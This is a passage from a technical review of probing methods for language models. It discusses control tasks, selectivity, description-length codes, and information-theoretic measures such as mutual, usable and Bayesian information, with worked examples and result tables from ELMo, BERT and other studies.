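|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the random model, prompting scored barely higher than always choosing the most common tag, which scores 12.58 per cent. By this measure, prompting learns the least by itself of the three methods. However, with the trained model it scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, which made it the least selective of the three.

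Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for the control score, since activations can't contain information about random labels. Under that assumption, a probe should do equally well on any model, but when they randomised the model's weights, the control score for prompting fell from 74.48 to 7.66 per cent, and the scores for the other two methods also fell. The network has no information about which label was assigned to "dog", but its activations can make the word easy or hard to distinguish from others, and a probe has to distinguish the word before it can match it to its label.

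The experiment doesn't show which of the two tests ranks the methods correctly. A prefix influences the attention steps inside the network, so prompting uses the trained network's processing to solve the control task. Prompting may fail on a random network simply because noise makes the prefix hard to train, a possibility that Li and colleagues raise. The effect of training on control scores also depends on the set-up. In GPT-2, the scores were higher with trained weights than with random ones, but in ELMo they were highest for the untrained contextualiser, which still used trained word vectors.

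A short calculation shows why the assumption matters. Let $T$ be the real label and $R$ the activation. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, split a probe's average loss into three parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + K_T$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the activation is observed. $I(T;R)$ is the information the activation carries about the label, and $K_T$, which is never negative, measures how far the probe falls short of the best possible prediction. Pimentel and colleagues had argued that there is no real difference between a probe learning a task and the activations encoding it. Zhu and Rudzicz reply that the distinction is valid because a low loss can come either from informative activations or from a probe that fits well.

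Now let $C$ be the control label. Selectivity, measured in loss instead of accuracy, is the control loss minus the real loss:

$$\big[H(C) - H(T)\big] + \big[I(T;R) - I(C;R)\big] + \big[K_C - K_T\big]$$

Zhu and Rudzicz take the random labels to be independent of the activations, which makes $I(C;R)$ a constant that they can set aside. But a control label is a function of the word. If the activation reveals which word it belongs to, it also reveals the label, so $I(C;R) = H(C)$ and the expression becomes

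$$-H(T \mid R) + K_C - K_T$$

where $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the real label that remains once the activation is known. The term $-H(T \mid R)$ is zero at best. Selectivity in this form can therefore be positive only if the probe fits the random labels less well than the real ones. An ideal probe, with $K_C = K_T = 0$, would never have positive selectivity, however much grammar the network had learned.

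Zhu and Rudzicz used their version of the argument to claim that selectivity is nearly equivalent to a rival criterion from Pimentel and colleagues, which uses control functions to alter the activations instead of the labels. Belinkov repeats this conclusion in his review, but Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments give it little support. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 means perfect agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz regard these correlations as high because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion agreed no better, but that comparison suggests all these rankings are noisy.

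Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it has only one label, so the task doesn't resemble language. They also question penalising a probe for memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. That objection is stronger against choosing probes by selectivity alone than against using selectivity to judge how much of a high accuracy could come from recall. Description length, a later measure, includes the probe's complexity in its score.

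### Random labels for words and for examples

The independence that Zhu and Rudzicz assume does hold for a different procedure, in which every example gets its own random label. Many papers also call this a control task, but Hewitt and Liang distinguish it from their own. In their control tasks, each word type gets one random label for all its occurrences, so there is a pattern to learn.

With labels shuffled example by example, there is no such pattern. A large probe may memorise its training examples, but this doesn't help it predict the labels of new ones, so its test accuracy will be close to chance. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict whether two countries share a border and then shuffled the answers. Across six models, accuracy was 81 to 87 per cent on the real task and 49 to 52 per cent on the shuffled one. *Knowing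 Before Answering* (2026) applies the same check to a probe with three classes. Across 13 models, accuracy was between 69 and 91 per cent with the real labels and about 33 per cent with shuffled ones.

Selectivity computed this way is just accuracy minus chance. A lookup table, a linear probe and a network with a thousand hidden units would all get about the same control score, so the comparison can't show which of them relies on recall. It can still help catch mistakes, such as copies of the same example in both the training and the test data, which may let a probe beat chance even on shuffled labels. *Knowing Before Answering* takes the result as evidence that the classifier isn't "simply separating arbitrary classes". Testing that would require arbitrary classes that persist from training to test, as they do in Hewitt and Liang's design.

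*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, assigns each question a fixed random answer from A to D and attributes any control score above chance to the probe's capacity. But a fixed answer helps a probe only if the same question, or a recognisably similar one, appears again in the test. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers report control-task baselines. They define control tasks as random labels assigned to inputs, without mentioning word types, so a researcher could follow the advice and end up with a chance baseline. Other work does use the original design. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023), for example, gives each word in the training set one of 17 random labels.

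Part of the difficulty is that many properties have no obvious equivalent of a word type. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words but are less clearly applicable to whole sentences, which rarely repeat. For sentences he recommends control datasets, an idea he developed with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy. They trained models on data in which the property of interest had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the model's task. Probes could sometimes still predict the property from these models.

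### Controls for position in a chain of thought

A suitable control task needs something that recurs across examples and that a probe might exploit. For words in a sentence, this is the word type. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had to find an equivalent for chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer.

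They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks and stored the activation for every token of each reasoning chain. They then asked each question again with an instruction to answer immediately, and replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with a stored one. If the model answered correctly, they labelled the stored activation "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They trained a linear probe to predict these labels and tested it on questions outside its training data. Its score was the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen recovering activation above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance. The average score was 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen.

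The probe might have achieved this without using any information about the reasoning. Activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could beat chance by detecting only an activation's rough position in the chain. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this possibility.

- The origin control gives every position in the chain one random label, which applies to all questions in the task. Every activation at position 40, say, might count as recovering. This is Hewitt and Liang's construction with positions in place of word types, and a probe can solve it only by working out the position.
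- The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the activations at the same position. If 30 per cent of activations at position 40 were recovering, 30 per cent still are, but which questions they belong to is now random. A probe can do well here only by learning how often each position succeeds.

Probes scored 0.615 on the origin control for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen, which gives selectivities of 0.221 and 0.197. On the within-position control they scored 0.552 and 0.532, which gives selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263. Position evidently helps a little, but most of the probe's advantage over chance remains when it can't use position. The within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, although Qwen's probe scored only 0.524 on Causal Judgement, with a selectivity of 0.042.

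The within-position control shuffles labels in a way that preserves one suspected shortcut, the success rate of each position, and removes every other link between activations and labels. Its score therefore measures how well a probe can do using that shortcut alone. Both controls address only position. A probe could also exploit token identity, since activations at digits, for example, might recover the answer more often than activations at commas. Testing this would require another control that assigns random labels to token types.

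### High selectivity without a trained network

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on a control task, where the labels are arbitrary. It can be high even if no network was involved. Suppose a researcher replaces the activations with vectors that record only the last three letters of each word. Many English words that end in "-ly" are adverbs, and many that end in "-ing" are verb forms, so a linear probe would tag a fair share of words correctly. It would do much worse on the control task, because "singing" and "running" have the same last three letters but probably different random labels. The probe would be selective, and the structure it relied on would come entirely from English spelling.

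Measurements on ELMo give an example that is nearly as clear. A linear probe reached 96.3 per cent accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6, even though the contextualiser, the part of the network that combines the words, was untrained. Some of that structure may come from the trained word vectors underneath, and the control task can't separate their contribution from the contextualiser's. It changes the labels but not the network, so it can't measure what training did to the network. Hewitt and Liang therefore present control tasks as a complement to random-weight baselines, which change the network and keep the labels.

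## Description length as a measure of how easily a property can be read

Two probes can both reach 97 per cent accuracy even if one applies a simple rule learned from a few hundred words and the other uses a long list learned from hundreds of thousands. Control tasks, which give each word type a random label, can expose such a list, but only with a suitable probe, which Hewitt and Liang had to find by trying different sizes. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose measuring the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They use description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits that the probe itself requires.

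### Sending the labels

Imagine two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If there are $K$ possible labels and she ignores the activations, each label costs $\log_2 K$ bits. This is the uniform code. If Alice and Bob share a probe, she can use its predictions instead, and the cost becomes

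$$L_p = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

If the probe gave a label a probability of 50 per cent, encoding that label takes 1 bit; at 95 per cent, it takes 0.07 bits. The total for all the labels is the loss that probes are usually trained to minimise, expressed in bits, so better predictions make the message shorter.

But Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, because she trained it on labels he hasn't seen, so her message must convey the probe too. Otherwise, if the probe had memorised every label, sending the labels would appear to take no bits. Voita and Titov use two codes whose lengths account for the probe.

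With the variational code, Alice sends the probe first and then the labels. She and Bob agree beforehand on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over the probe's weights. Training produces a second distribution, $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that need exact values and wide for weights that don't. The total cost is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}[L_p]$$

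The left-hand term measures how far $\beta$ has moved from the prior, which is the number of bits needed to describe the probe. With a standard normal prior, a weight centred on 1 takes about 3.3 bits if its standard deviation is 0.1 and 6.6 bits if it is 0.01, so each further decimal digit of precision adds 3.3 bits. A weight that stays at the prior takes no bits. The right-hand term is the average of $L_p$, the number of bits needed to encode the labels, over probes drawn from $\beta$. Training minimises the sum of both terms. Voita and Titov chose priors that favour zero weights, so training also removes units that take more bits to describe than they save on the labels.

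With the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree on its architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure, and they divide the data into blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to send the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels:

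$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} C_j$$

Here $C_j$ is the code length of the labels in block $j$, calculated like $L_p$, using a probe trained on all the earlier blocks. The description length of the probe is included implicitly in the early blocks, where labels need longer codes because the probe has not learned much yet. Voita and Titov's first block holds 0.1 per cent of the data, and the later blocks end at 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 per cent and so on, roughly doubling each time.

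### A worked example of the online code

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 binary labels for a property and wants to know whether the property is easier to read from network A or network B. The researcher divides the labels into blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000.

| Labels | A: bits per label | A: cost | B: bits per label | B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
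| 101–200 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 | 60 |
| Total | | 240 | | 390 |

Both probes end at 0.1 bits per label, so a test of their final accuracy would probably show no difference. But the probe on B needed 400 labels to reach that level, while the probe on A was doing well after 100. The uniform code would take 1,000 bits, so the labels compress by a factor of 4.2 with A and 2.6 with B.

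Voita and Titov also show how to split the length of an online code into a part for the labels and a part for the probe. If the final probe were available from the start, the code length would be only its loss on the data, which in this example is $1{,}000 \times 0.1 = 100$ bits. The remaining 140 bits for A and 290 for B come from having to learn the probe.

### Results on control tasks

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They also probed layer 0, the embedding layer, which ignores context. The table gives code lengths in kilobits, compared with about 5,100 for the uniform code.

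| ELMo layer | Accuracy: tags | Accuracy: control | Variational: tags | Variational: control | Online: tags | Online: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real tags, yet the random labels take 267 kilobits to send and the real tags take 163. Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy gives the wrong answer here and description length the right one. But the accuracy figures are to be expected, because a random label depends only on the word, which layer 0 identifies, while the tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence, which layer 0 does not represent. The code length shows that the random labels take more effort to learn, even though the probe eventually predicts them better. Voita and Titov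 write that the codes for random labels are at least twice as long as those for real tags, but on layer 0 they are only 1.6 to 1.7 times as long. On layers 1 and 2 they are five to six times as long.

The variational code also shows how large a probe each task needs. Training began with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and pruned whatever was not worth its cost:

| ELMo layer | Tags: units left | Control: units left |
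|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406–33–49 | 427–214–137 |
| 1 | 664–55–35 | 824–272–260 |
| 2 | 750–75–41 | 815–308–481 |

For real tags, each hidden layer kept between 33 and 75 units. Hewitt and Liang, who set layer sizes by hand, had found that small hidden layers were enough for tagging but not for memorising, and here training produced the same result.

Voita and Titov then varied the probe, using one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control task than for real tags in eight of these ten settings and lower in the other two. The variational code length for real tags varied little, from 159 to 163 kilobits on layer 0, 82 to 85 on layer 1 and 99 to 103 on layer 2. Control codes varied more, ranging from 611 to 875 kilobits on layer 2, where they were longest for the smallest probes, which have little capacity to memorise. The control code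 was longer than the real one in every setting.

The random seed also affected accuracy more than it affected code length. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48 against 97.31 per cent) and less accurate with another (97.38 against 97.48), while the code lengths still clearly distinguished the layers.

Description length and selectivity rank these layers differently for parts of speech. Layer 1 has the shorter code, but layer 2 has the larger gap between real and control accuracy because its control accuracy is lower. Hewitt and Liang also found a larger gap for layer 2. Unlike selectivity, description length does not correct for word identity, so a probe can get a short code partly by matching words to their usual tags.

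### Trained and random versions of ELMo

A separate experiment compared ELMo with a copy in which random orthonormal matrices replaced all weights above layer 0. The copy kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so any difference comes from training in the layers that combine words. Voita and Titov used seven tasks: tagging parts of speech, labelling phrases (constituents), labelling grammatical links (dependencies), classifying named entities, labelling semantic roles such as agent, deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference), and classifying the relation between two nouns. The data and the probe differed from those of the control-task experiment, so the figures for parts of speech differ too. These are the code lengths for layer 1, in kilobits:

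| Task | Variational: layer 0 | Variational: trained | Variational: random | Online: layer 0 | Online: trained | Online: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 483 | 209 | 273 | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Constituents | 1,181 | 603 | 877 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Dependencies | 158 | 80 | 103 | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Named entities | 40 | 27 | 34 | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 411 | 228 | 306 | 381 | 212 | 365 |
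| Coreference | 57.4 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 60 | 51 | 65 |
| Relations | 11.5 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

The trained model had the shorter code on every task. The same was true on layer 2, except for coreference, where the variational code was 56.8 kilobits with trained weights and 54.3 with random ones. That layer's online code for coreference was shorter for the trained model (55 kilobits against 65), and an ordinary probe was also more accurate on it. The variational probe was slightly less accurate on the trained model than on the random one (90.29 against 90.45 per cent), so the exception may have more to do with how that probe trained than with ELMo.

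The trained model was also more accurate in all of these comparisons, especially for constituents, where it scored 86.4 per cent against 77.6. The advantage of description length is clearest when accuracies are high and close together. For parts of speech, the accuracies were 97.8 and 95.7 per cent, but the random model's online code was 53 per cent longer.

The table can also be used to estimate how much of the benefit of context depends on training. For parts of speech, the variational code is 274 kilobits shorter at the trained layer 1 than at layer 0. At the random layer 1 it is 210 kilobits shorter, 77 per cent of the trained model's reduction, because even random weights mix in information about neighbouring words. This figure is well above half, although Voita and Titov write that the random model gains at most half as much from context as the trained one.

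The variational and online codes can give very different estimates of how much training contributed. For constituents, the random layer's saving is 53 per cent of the trained layer's with the variational code but only 12 per cent with the online code. For semantic roles the figures are 57 and 9 per cent, and for coreference the random layer's online code is longer than that of layer 0. Voita and Titov stress that the two codes agree, which is almost always true of whether the trained or the random model is better.

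### What the result depends on

The two codes are related through a quantity that statisticians call the evidence, the probability that a family of probes assigned to the labels before seeing any of them:

$$Z = \int p_\theta(y_{1:n} \mid h_{1:n})\,\alpha(\theta)\,d\theta = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1},\, h_{1:n})$$

Here $\theta$ is a probe's weights. The product on the right describes an ideal online code of length $-\log_2 Z$, in which each prediction averages over all probes in the family, weighted by how well they fit the labels so far. The variational code for the same prior has length $-\log_2 Z + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \text{posterior})$, where the posterior is the exact distribution over weights given the labels. The variational code can therefore never be shorter than the ideal online code, and it is longer when $\beta$ approximates the posterior poorly. Earlier work on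 images by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier found that variational codes were much too long. Voita and Titov suggest that the particular variational method caused this.

Since $\alpha$ appears in the formula, the result depends on the prior. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object that a researcher can always "hack" the prior to favour certain probes. For example, if the prior were concentrated on the weights of a finished part-of-speech tagger, sending that tagger would take almost no bits. The online code has no explicit prior, but its starting weights and training procedure have a similar effect. A probe that started as a finished tagger would again need few bits.

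Pimentel and colleagues also warn against looking for simplicity alone. When they limited linear probes to very low complexity, the best input was a one-hot code, which gives each word type its own coordinate and contains no other information. Probes did worse with BERT, a widely used language model. Simple probes can use little beyond word identity, which a one-hot code presents in the most convenient form. Pimentel and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes and comparing the whole curves.

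Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* that networks should not all be tested with the same probe. They calculate the evidence for many linear and nonlinear probes and use the best one for each set of activations. The best probe varied considerably across 28 tasks, and it was usually nonlinear on tasks about single words or pairs of words. Voita and Titov's ten settings don't rule out this problem, since all their probes had at least one hidden layer.

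Immer and colleagues never found that random vectors did better than those from a trained model. But they drew a new random vector for each occurrence of a word, so the vectors contained no information. The random ELMo is a harder comparison because it passes on information about the sentence.

The comparison also depends on the amount of data. In the worked example, suppose the researcher collects 9,000 more labels and both probes stay at 0.1 bits per label. The totals become 1,140 and 1,290 bits, so B's code is only 13 per cent longer than A's, compared with 63 per cent before. More data can also reverse a ranking. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, computed online codes for part-of-speech tagging with ELMo. With 461 examples, layer 0 had the shortest code, and layer 1's code was 14 per cent longer. With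 474,838 examples, layer 1 had the shortest code, and layer 0's code was 76 per cent longer.

Whitney and colleagues explain the reversal with an invented task. Each input is a string of $d$ random bits, and its label depends on whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd or even number of ones. One representation gives the correct label with occasional errors, and the other gives the raw bits. Suppose that errors occur 10 per cent of the time and that $d = 100$. The noisy labels are useful immediately, but each true label still takes 0.47 bits to encode, however many examples there are. With the raw bits, a suitable algorithm can do little better than chance until it has seen about 100 examples. It can then work out the hidden subset and predict every label exactly. The noisy labels therefore give the shorter code for 100 examples, at about 47 bits against 100, but the longer one for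 1,000 examples, at about 470 against 100.

Their remedy, surplus description length, counts only the loss above a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that the researcher chooses in advance:

$$L_{\text{surplus}} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; \ell_i - \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the expected loss on a new example after training on $i$ examples. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the surplus in the worked example is 140 bits for A and 290 for B, and adding more labels does not change either value. If the data run out before a probe reaches the tolerance, the method gives only a lower bound. This happened for all three ELMo layers with 461 examples, a size at which description length already ranked layer 0 best. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that the surplus still depends on the choice of probe and training procedure.

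The division into blocks also affects the length of an online code. If the first block in the worked example ended at 200 instead of 100, the totals would be 300 and 400 bits, and the difference between the networks would shrink from 150 bits to 100 although neither network had changed. The order of the examples matters too, especially in small datasets, so comparisons should use the same order or average over several orders.

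### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still choose description length mainly for the reasons Voita and Titov gave. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on their settings. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), which looks for phonetic properties of speech sounds in models of word formation, uses it because a probe can do well even with random labels or an untrained network. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs of small language models, trains probes on a description-length loss to follow how linguistic information develops during training.

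*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* reports compression, the length of the uniform code divided by that of the online code, so that languages with datasets of different sizes can be compared. When some labels are much more common than others, this ratio can be high even if the probe doesn't use the activations. If 90 per cent of examples in a two-way task have the same label, a probe that has learned only this proportion needs 0.47 bits per label, a compression of 2.1. Balancing the classes, or comparing the result with a code based on label frequencies, avoids the problem.

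*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the online code with control tasks to study Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. In this paper, a probe is selective if it shortens the code for the real labels while the code for the control labels stays about as long as the uniform code, or longer. Probes would fail this criterion on Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, whose labels compressed by a factor of 7 to 19 in Voita and Titov's main experiment. The criterion makes sense only for control labels drawn independently for each example.

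*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) applies the same calculation to word scores instead of activations. It assesses methods that highlight the words behind a model's answer by measuring how many bits it takes to send whether the answer came from a supplied document or from the model's memory, given only the scores of the top highlighted words. It uses the online code because the variational code depends strongly on its prior, and it averages over ten random orders of the data.

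Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, study fine-tuning, the further training of a whole model on a particular task. They want to know whether it teaches a model something new or brings out an ability it already had. Their measure subtracts the final model's loss on new data from the online code:

$$L_{\text{excess}} = L_{\text{online}} - n \cdot \ell_{\text{test}}$$

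This excess closely resembles the part of the online code that Voita and Titov assign to the probe. If every example has its own random label, the excess is close to zero, because the model predicts new labels no better at the end of training than at the start. The online code is long in that case, so the two quantities measure different things. Donoway and colleagues caution that the excess measures predictive compression by a particular training algorithm, not information in a model's representations.

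### Ease of reading, learning and use

A short code does not show that the network learned the property. The previous section's vectors, which record only the last three letters of each word, would also shorten the code for English parts of speech. ELMo with random upper layers compressed part-of-speech labels by a factor of about 40, and its word vectors alone by about 24. With trained upper layers, the factor was between about 45 and 59, depending on the layer and the code. Only a comparison of these figures can show the effect of training, and here it shows the effect only on the upper layers, because the random copy kept the trained word vectors.

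A short code also does not show that the network uses the property. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied versions of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often learn the shortcut of answering yes when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Several training methods discourage this by giving less weight to examples that a weaker model can solve with the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes to detect the word overlap and measured the length of the online code on balanced data.

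On test cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, an ordinarily trained model was right 38.9 per cent of the time, and the overlap labels compressed by a factor of 3.2. A model trained with one of the methods for discouraging the shortcut was right 74.0 per cent of the time, yet the labels compressed by a factor of 4.9. Overlap was easier to read in the model whose answers depended on it less. This may be because a model has to detect overlap to discount it. To test this, a researcher would have to change the overlap information inside the network and see how the answers respond.

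## What the activations add to the input

A network computes its activations from its input, so anyone who has the input has, in principle, everything the activations contain. The data-processing inequality makes this precise. For a label $T$, an input $X$ and any function $f$,

$$I(T; f(X)) \le I(T; X)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information (also called Shannon information), the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing the input can lose information about the label, but it can't add any. If a probe detects nouns in a network's activations, the input sentence already contained at least as much information about which words are nouns as the activations do.

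### Why mutual information can't tell networks apart

Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as an attempt to estimate $I(T;R)$, where $R$ is the activation. This explains their preference for the strongest probe, whose loss gives the tightest estimate. But they also show that the quantity reveals little about the network. Suppose no two sentences produce the same activations. Then some function $f^{-1}$ turns the activations back into the sentence, and applying the inequality twice gives

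$$I(T;X) \ge I(T;f(X)) \ge I\big(T;f^{-1}(f(X))\big) = I(T;X)$$

The quantities at the two ends are equal, so those in between are too. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, whatever BERT has learned.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves the assumption for the type of transformer behind most current language models. The proof treats the distance between the last-token activations of two different prompts as a function of the network's weights. This function is smooth enough that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. It also shows that gradient descent can't move the weights into that set. The theorem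 requires smooth nonlinearities, and coarse rounding could still give two prompts the same activations, but billions of comparisons on six models found no such collision.

The theorem holds both before and after training. An untrained network preserves the text as completely as a trained one, so mutual information can't show what training contributed.

Recovering the text still takes computation. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm needs the activations at every position of a layer. It tries vocabulary items in the first position until one reproduces the stored activation, keeps that token and moves on to the next position. A linear probe cannot do this kind of search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that the activations have only one correct source text and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

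### Control functions in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions as a baseline for $I(T;R)$. A control function $c$ removes something from the activation and leaves the labels alone. Theirs maps each activation back to its word type and then looks up a fixed vector for that word, which removes the influence of the sentence. The gain is the information that this step destroys:

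$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

They estimated it by training one probe on BERT's activations and another on the fixed vectors, and subtracting the first probe's loss from the second's. For each estimate they trained 50 multilayer probes and kept the best. The fixed vectors were either fastText embeddings, which are learned from large amounts of text but don't depend on the sentence the word appears in, or one-hot codes, which only identify the word. The table gives the gains in bits for tagging parts of speech and for labelling the grammatical link between a word and its parent.

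| Language | Tags: over fastText | Tags: over one-hot | Links: over fastText | Links: over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Czech | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| English | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Finnish | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indonesian | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Korean | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| Marathi | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
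| Tamil | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.27 |
| Telugu | −0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Turkish | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Urdu | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

BERT gave more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It gave more information about grammatical links in all eleven, but the difference was at most 12 per cent of the total uncertainty about the label. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a word's part of speech is not very ambiguous, which makes tagging a poor test of what a network has learned about syntax.

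The true gain can't be negative, so the negative estimates must be wrong. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to probes trained on limited data. Comparing the two baselines gives stronger evidence that the estimates are unreliable. A fastText vector and a one-hot code both identify the word, so they carry the same Shannon information about its tag. Yet in Tamil, which had only 6,329 training tokens, BERT's gain was −0.11 bits over fastText and 0.99 bits over the one-hot code. The difference of 1.10 bits measures how much easier it is to learn tags from fastText vectors than from one-hot codes.

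Perfect probes would remove this problem, but the gain would then equal $I(T;X \mid W)$, the information the sentence $X$ adds about a tag $T$ once the word $W$ is known. This quantity is a property of the language, so it would be the same for any network that preserves its input.

### Information that a probe can use

Usable information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, limits what the probe may do. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains is the loss of the best probe in the family:

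$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(T \mid R)\big]$$

and the usable information is the reduction from the best prediction that the family can make without $R$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

Processing can increase usable information. In the earlier task, a linear probe has to pick out words that either have a capital letter or open a sentence, but not both, from one coordinate for each property. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe does no better than chance, so the usable information is zero. A layer that computes the combination and stores it in a third coordinate raises the usable information to one bit, while the Shannon information is one bit both before and after.

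Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the example of an encrypted document. It has the same mutual information with the document's topic as the decrypted text, because mutual information places no limit on the computation used to extract the topic, including breaking the code. They conclude that mutual information was the wrong target for probing. Usable information is always measured relative to a family of functions $\mathcal{V}$, and Hewitt and colleagues regard the choice of family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains all functions, usable information is the same as Shannon information.

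Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the data instead. They imagine an agent that starts with prior beliefs and learns from $N$ labelled examples. Its Bayesian information is

$$I_N(R \to T) = H_N(T) - H_N(T \mid R)$$

where $H_N$ is the agent's average loss on new examples. This can be negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but the agent expects them to match with probability 2/3. Without seeing the first coin, it predicts the second at a cost of 1 bit. After seeing the first coin, its cost averages $-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac23 - \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac13 \approx 1.085$ bits, so the information is about −0.085 bits.

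Pimentel and Cotterell found a similar pattern with real activations when they trained probes on 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to a whole treebank, in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. With very few English examples, BERT and two related models gave negative information about grammatical links because the probes overfitted the models' high-dimensional activations, while fastText gave positive information. With plenty of English data, the related model ALBERT gave the most information. On parts of speech, random word vectors slowly approached fastText as the dataset grew, as expected if both identify the word.

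As $N$ grows, Bayesian information approaches Shannon information if the agent's beliefs allow for the true distribution. Otherwise it approaches usable information. The online code from the previous section adds up the agent's losses along the whole learning curve, so it keeps growing with the data. Bayesian information gives the value at one point on the curve, so a researcher who reports it also has to report $N$.

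### Conditional probing

Once information is relative to a probe, subtracting a baseline's score is no longer the same as measuring what the activation adds to that baseline. The usual comparison, which Hewitt and colleagues call baselined probing, is

$$\mathrm{Perf}(R) - \mathrm{Perf}(B)$$

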